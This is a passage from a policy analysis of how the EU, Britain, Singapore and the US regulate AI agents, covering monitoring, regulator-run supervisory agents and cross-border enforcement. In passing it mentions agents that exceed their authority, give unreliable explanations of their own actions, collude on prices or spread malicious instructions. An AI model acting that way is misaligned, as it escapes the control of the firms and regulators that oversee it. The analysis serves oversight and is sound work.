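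Agents that change with use are harder to regulate. Under the Act, a change that the developer didn't plan for can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment if it affects whether the system complies. For example, a recruitment agent might remember which candidates managers liked and, after six months, rank applicants differently. Unless someone can trace the change, nobody can tell whether the agent still complies. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable changes in behaviour can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

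That conclusion suggests the Act could be stricter on agents than its critics imply. From December 2027, the developer would have to make such changes traceable or keep the agent off the EU market. The rule's effect depends largely on whether authorities enforce it and what the technical standards require. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

### Britain's four regulators

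Britain relies on regulators that each apply existing law in their own field. The FCA covers finance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) covers data protection, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) covers competition and consumer law, and Ofcom covers communications and online safety. They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) states that AI agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes". Its example is a shop's AI assistant, which could concern all four DRCF regulators at once. It also warns that harm can arise across a network even if each agent seems harmless. The paper is for discussion and doesn't set policy.

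The regulators took a firmer position in the autumn. On October 30, they issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing rules apply to personal agents. According to the National Law Review (2026), it confirms that organisations must comply with existing law when they deploy agents, and that regulators "will not hesitate to use their powers". On November 16, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers. The Legal 500 reports that in this letter the DRCF asks firms to approach regulators early, meet the applicable rules before launch and check later product changes against them.

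Meta's launch of Muse that month was an early test of this approach. On November 24, the CMA announced that Meta had changed its consumer terms after talks between the two, and that the CMA would keep reviewing how the agent works in practice. The CMA has a strong position in such talks because, as Mondaq notes, its new direct powers to enforce consumer law apply to an agent's conduct as they do to a person's.

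*Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) reports that the ICO plans to publish its guidance on agents in spring 2027 and promises to supervise new products closely until then. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that financial firms must show that they understand the controls needed to manage an agent's risks in real time. This requirement is one of the clearest links between British regulation and monitoring, but it applies only to regulated financial firms.

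### Singapore's advice and America's sector rules

On January 22, 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a voluntary framework for agentic AI. It advises firms to assess risks in advance and limit each agent's tools, data and independence. It also recommends making people clearly accountable and requiring agents to wait for approval at certain points. Under the framework, firms should test agents both separately and together, release them gradually, monitor them continuously, and give users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

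Singapore's advice on testing agents together does more to address collective harm than the EU's high-risk duties do, but a firm that ignores it breaks no law. The authority calls the framework a living document and can revise it much faster than a parliament can amend a statute. Firms remain responsible under Singapore's laws for what their agents do. The financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has more direct power over the firms it licenses. In November 2025, it proposed guidelines on managing AI risk that also cover agents.

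In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols that let different companies' agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. In March, NIST published a report on the challenges of monitoring AI systems after deployment. NIST can't compel anyone to follow its standards, but customers can write them into contracts, and courts may consider them when deciding whether a firm was careless.

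Unlike NIST, FINRA can enforce its rules, which apply whatever technology a broker uses. A broker must supervise its business, keep records and give them to FINRA on request. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority, or take so many steps that their decisions become hard to trace. It suggested that brokers track agents' actions and monitor which systems the agents can reach. These suggestions create no new duties, but FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a broker that fails to supervise its business.

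FINRA's rules, together with the automatic checks the SEC requires before an order reaches the market, come closer to the layered framework than anything else in force for agents. They combine a legal duty, a technical control, records and an authority that can remove a firm. But they cover only brokers, not the companies that build the brokers' models.

### Is existing law enough?

The case for relying on existing law is that it regulates harm whatever the cause. A shop that misleads a customer breaks the same law whether the message came from an employee or an AI agent. Regulators have also refused to let organisations blame their software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate,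 but the data protection authority rejected this because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its results is responsible for them.

Regulators can also use existing law now. The CMA secured changes to Meta's terms in the month Muse launched, whereas the EU's high-risk duties are still a year away. PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026) reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June that "Legislation will never keep up" and concluded that regulators have to change how they work. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, organisations that the DRCF consulted preferred clearer existing rules to a new law on agents. But organisations that would have to obey a new law have a reason to oppose it.

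One argument against relying on existing law is that most regulation assumes the firm using a technology knows its risks and can control them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that with agents, the developer may know the model's weaknesses without knowing how a bank will use it, and the bank may not know about those weaknesses. Regulators also expect firms to explain their failures, but an agent's explanations of its own actions can be unreliable.

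Some gaps come from laws written for older products. Ofcom could investigate whether the platform X had protected its users from illegal AI-generated images, but it had no power to investigate how the standalone Grok chatbot created such images.

Overlapping laws can discourage monitoring. If a bank's monitoring shows that its lending agent treats some groups unfairly, the finding could be evidence that the bank breached financial rules, data protection law and the AI Act. A bank that did not monitor its agent would have less evidence against it. Protecting firms that report early would solve this problem only if all the regulators involved agreed to it.

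Existing law therefore seems to be enough in most cases where one firm controls the agent that does the harm. It is much weaker when several firms' agents cause the harm together. In the run on the payment company, all twelve furniture makers followed the law. A cash requirement for the payment company could still have prevented the run, but no regulator has a similar power over the three agents that together made the sawmill lose its order.

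The paper favours adapting existing regulation and extending it to AI suppliers. Britain can already do this in finance, where the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The supplier must then assess itself every year, rehearse its response to incidents and submit to an annual review. In July, the paper expected the Treasury to designate major AI providers by the end of 2026. The FCA also requires regulated firms' outsourcing contracts to give it access to suppliers' data and premises.

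The paper also suggests that major AI providers might have to analyse system-wide risks themselves, because regulators may lack the expertise. This suggestion deserves more caution, partly because Microsoft, a major AI provider, funded the research. Even without that connection, it would be unwise to rely only on the companies whose products may cause a shared failure to look for it.

### Too few experts

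Legal powers are of little use without people who can apply them. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025 across six units, only two of which enforce the rules that matter for agents. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice proposed 100 staff for the AI safety unit alone. METR had 30 staff working almost entirely on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models, which are only part of the AI Office's job.

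Pay makes it hard to hire more people. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for senior technical staff:

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some above $724,000 |

The comparison is rough because EU officials pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, and METR recruits mainly in California, where salaries are high. But the pay gap with the UK AI Security Institute, another public body, suggests that the EU could pay more without matching private companies. The AI Office also has no clear source of computing power for testing advanced models, whereas the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

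Staff shortages would be a bigger problem for authorities overseeing networks than for those overseeing single models. To investigate the timber purchase, an authority would need someone who understands agents, someone who understands payments and someone who can combine three firms' logs. Few national authorities are likely to have all three kinds of expertise.

### Regulators with agents of their own

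The FCA hopes AI can do part of this work. The National Law Review reports that the FCA intends to become an "agentic regulator". The FCA is building a "first responder" agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale financial markets. According to Rathi, the agent will use the FCA's data sets, which take in a billion rows a day, to find market abuse faster. The FCA also plans AI tools for overseeing 60,000 legal and accounting firms whose anti-money-laundering controls it will supervise from 2028. Human supervisors would have more time for complex cases.

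This kind of supervision could detect patterns that no single firm can see. If agents at 300 small firms all sold the same bond after reading the same false report, each firm would see only its own sale, but the FCA could see all 300. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* goes further than the FCA and predicts that supervision of autonomous AI will have to happen in real time, almost certainly with AI doing most of it.

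Like other monitors, the FCA's agent could produce many false alerts. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 9,000 firms each week, staff would have 90 innocent firms to check. The Mills Review, which recommended this kind of supervision to the FCA, warns that closer monitoring could discourage innovation if the FCA sets its thresholds badly. Firms should be able to ask a person to review the agent's conclusions about them.

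The FCA's agent could also miss the same problems as the agents it supervises, so the FCA needs a different kind of check as well, such as fixed rules. The transaction reports the FCA receives show what firms traded but not what their agents told one another.

The CMA already uses a tool that scans public tenders for signs that bidders have secretly agreed on prices, and it plans to develop agents that detect harm to consumers. It says its technology adds to legal and economic analysis rather than replacing it. That seems right for suspected collusion between agents, because price patterns alone can't prove it.

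### Three firms in three countries

Suppose the furniture maker is in Leeds, the timber yard is in Sweden and the payment company is in Singapore. The AI Act can apply to a firm outside the EU if people in the EU use its AI system's output. The furniture maker's order takes effect in Sweden, so the Act might cover its agent but would impose few duties for a Swedish authority to enforce.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore would be in a stronger position, because it could demand the payment company's records and restrict its business. But it would need logs from Leeds and Sweden to learn how the other two agents used the word "authorised", and it has no power to demand them there. The FCA could also act if the payment company offered regulated services in Britain. The ICO and the CMA would probably have no role, because the order involved no personal data and no consumers.

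Disputes over jurisdiction can take years. In May 2022, the ICO fined the American company Clearview AI about £7.5 million for collecting images of people's faces from the internet. Clearview argued that British data protection law didn't apply because it was based abroad and served only foreign law enforcement and national security agencies. A tribunal agreed in 2023. In October 2025, a higher tribunal ruled that the law did apply and sent the case back to decide the remaining issues. An agent could run many millions of times in the three years and five months between the fine and that ruling.

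In practice, an authority's strongest power over a foreign company is usually to keep it out of the local market. This works well against a company such as Meta, which wants British customers, but badly against someone who runs an agent from abroad and has no customers or assets in the country. Even within the EU, the Commission needs national authorities' help to enforce its decisions by physical coercion. Governments may also object when another country regulates their companies.

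### Getting the evidence across a border

Firms may delete their logs before a foreign authority can obtain them. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but a formal request for evidence from another country can take longer than that. A sensible first step is to ask the firm only to preserve its logs immediately, so that lawyers can argue later about who may read them.

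The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime already lets member countries ask one another to preserve electronic evidence quickly. It could help after a suspected hack, such as an agent breaking into a foreign government's website. It wouldn't help with the timber purchase, which was a misunderstanding and not a crime.

Financial regulation offers a useful model for cases that aren't crimes. Since 2002, IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, has had a single agreement under which members obtain and share records for one another's investigations. Without it, 20 countries would need 190 separate agreements to cover every pair. A similar agreement for agent incidents could specify which records authorities will collect for one another and how they will protect trade secrets. It would be harder to negotiate than IOSCO's, because countries broadly agree about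 fraud but disagree about matters such as online speech.

The countries that sign would also need domestic authorities with the right powers. An agreement between AI regulators wouldn't help them get the timber yard's log if no Swedish authority could demand it from a company that sells timber.

### What common standards could do

Common standards could prevent some cross-border disputes or make them easier to resolve. If all three firms had used a standard order form with separate fields for "within budget" and "approved for payment", the payment company's agent would have waited for approval. A firm could also use a common stop message to tell other firms' agents that a transaction is in doubt and that they should hold it.

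NIST's initiative aims for industry-led standards that other countries adopt, while European bodies are separately writing standards to support the AI Act. If the standards diverge, a firm that trades in both markets may have to keep two sets of records. It would help if the standards bodies first agreed on a small common core, such as how to identify an agent, its owner and a contact who can stop it.

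Privacy regulators have started to coordinate their positions. In November, their international forum, the Global Privacy Assembly, adopted a resolution on agentic AI that the ICO co-sponsored. Such resolutions don't bind companies, but they can help regulators give consistent instructions.

### Who acts when nobody governs the whole network?

In an open network, only organisations that control something the agents need can respond. Suppose a malicious instruction spreads among shopping agents in 40 countries and makes them buy worthless gift cards. A model developer could block the instruction for every agent that runs on its servers. Payment companies could hold gift card purchases made by agents, and online shops could refuse them. None of these firms can see the whole problem, but together they could stop most of the damage.

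Authorities can push some of these firms to act. The AI Office could press a developer whose model posed a large-scale risk, and financial regulators could press payment companies. But no authority has a duty to coordinate the response. Regulators in 40 countries might each assume that another was dealing with the problem, or give the same company conflicting orders.

Authorities in different countries could agree in advance on who leads for each type of shared service. For example, the regulator that already supervises a payment company could lead when harm passes through that company, and warn the other authorities. Each country would name a contact who can be reached at any hour, and the authorities would rehearse a joint halt once a year. This would not require a new international regulator, but some countries would have to give their authorities the power to order a halt.

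Such an agreement wouldn't stop everyone, because a government might shelter people who use agents for fraud, and developers can't switch off models that others have downloaded. In those cases, payment companies and online services would often be the last places where anyone could stop the agents.
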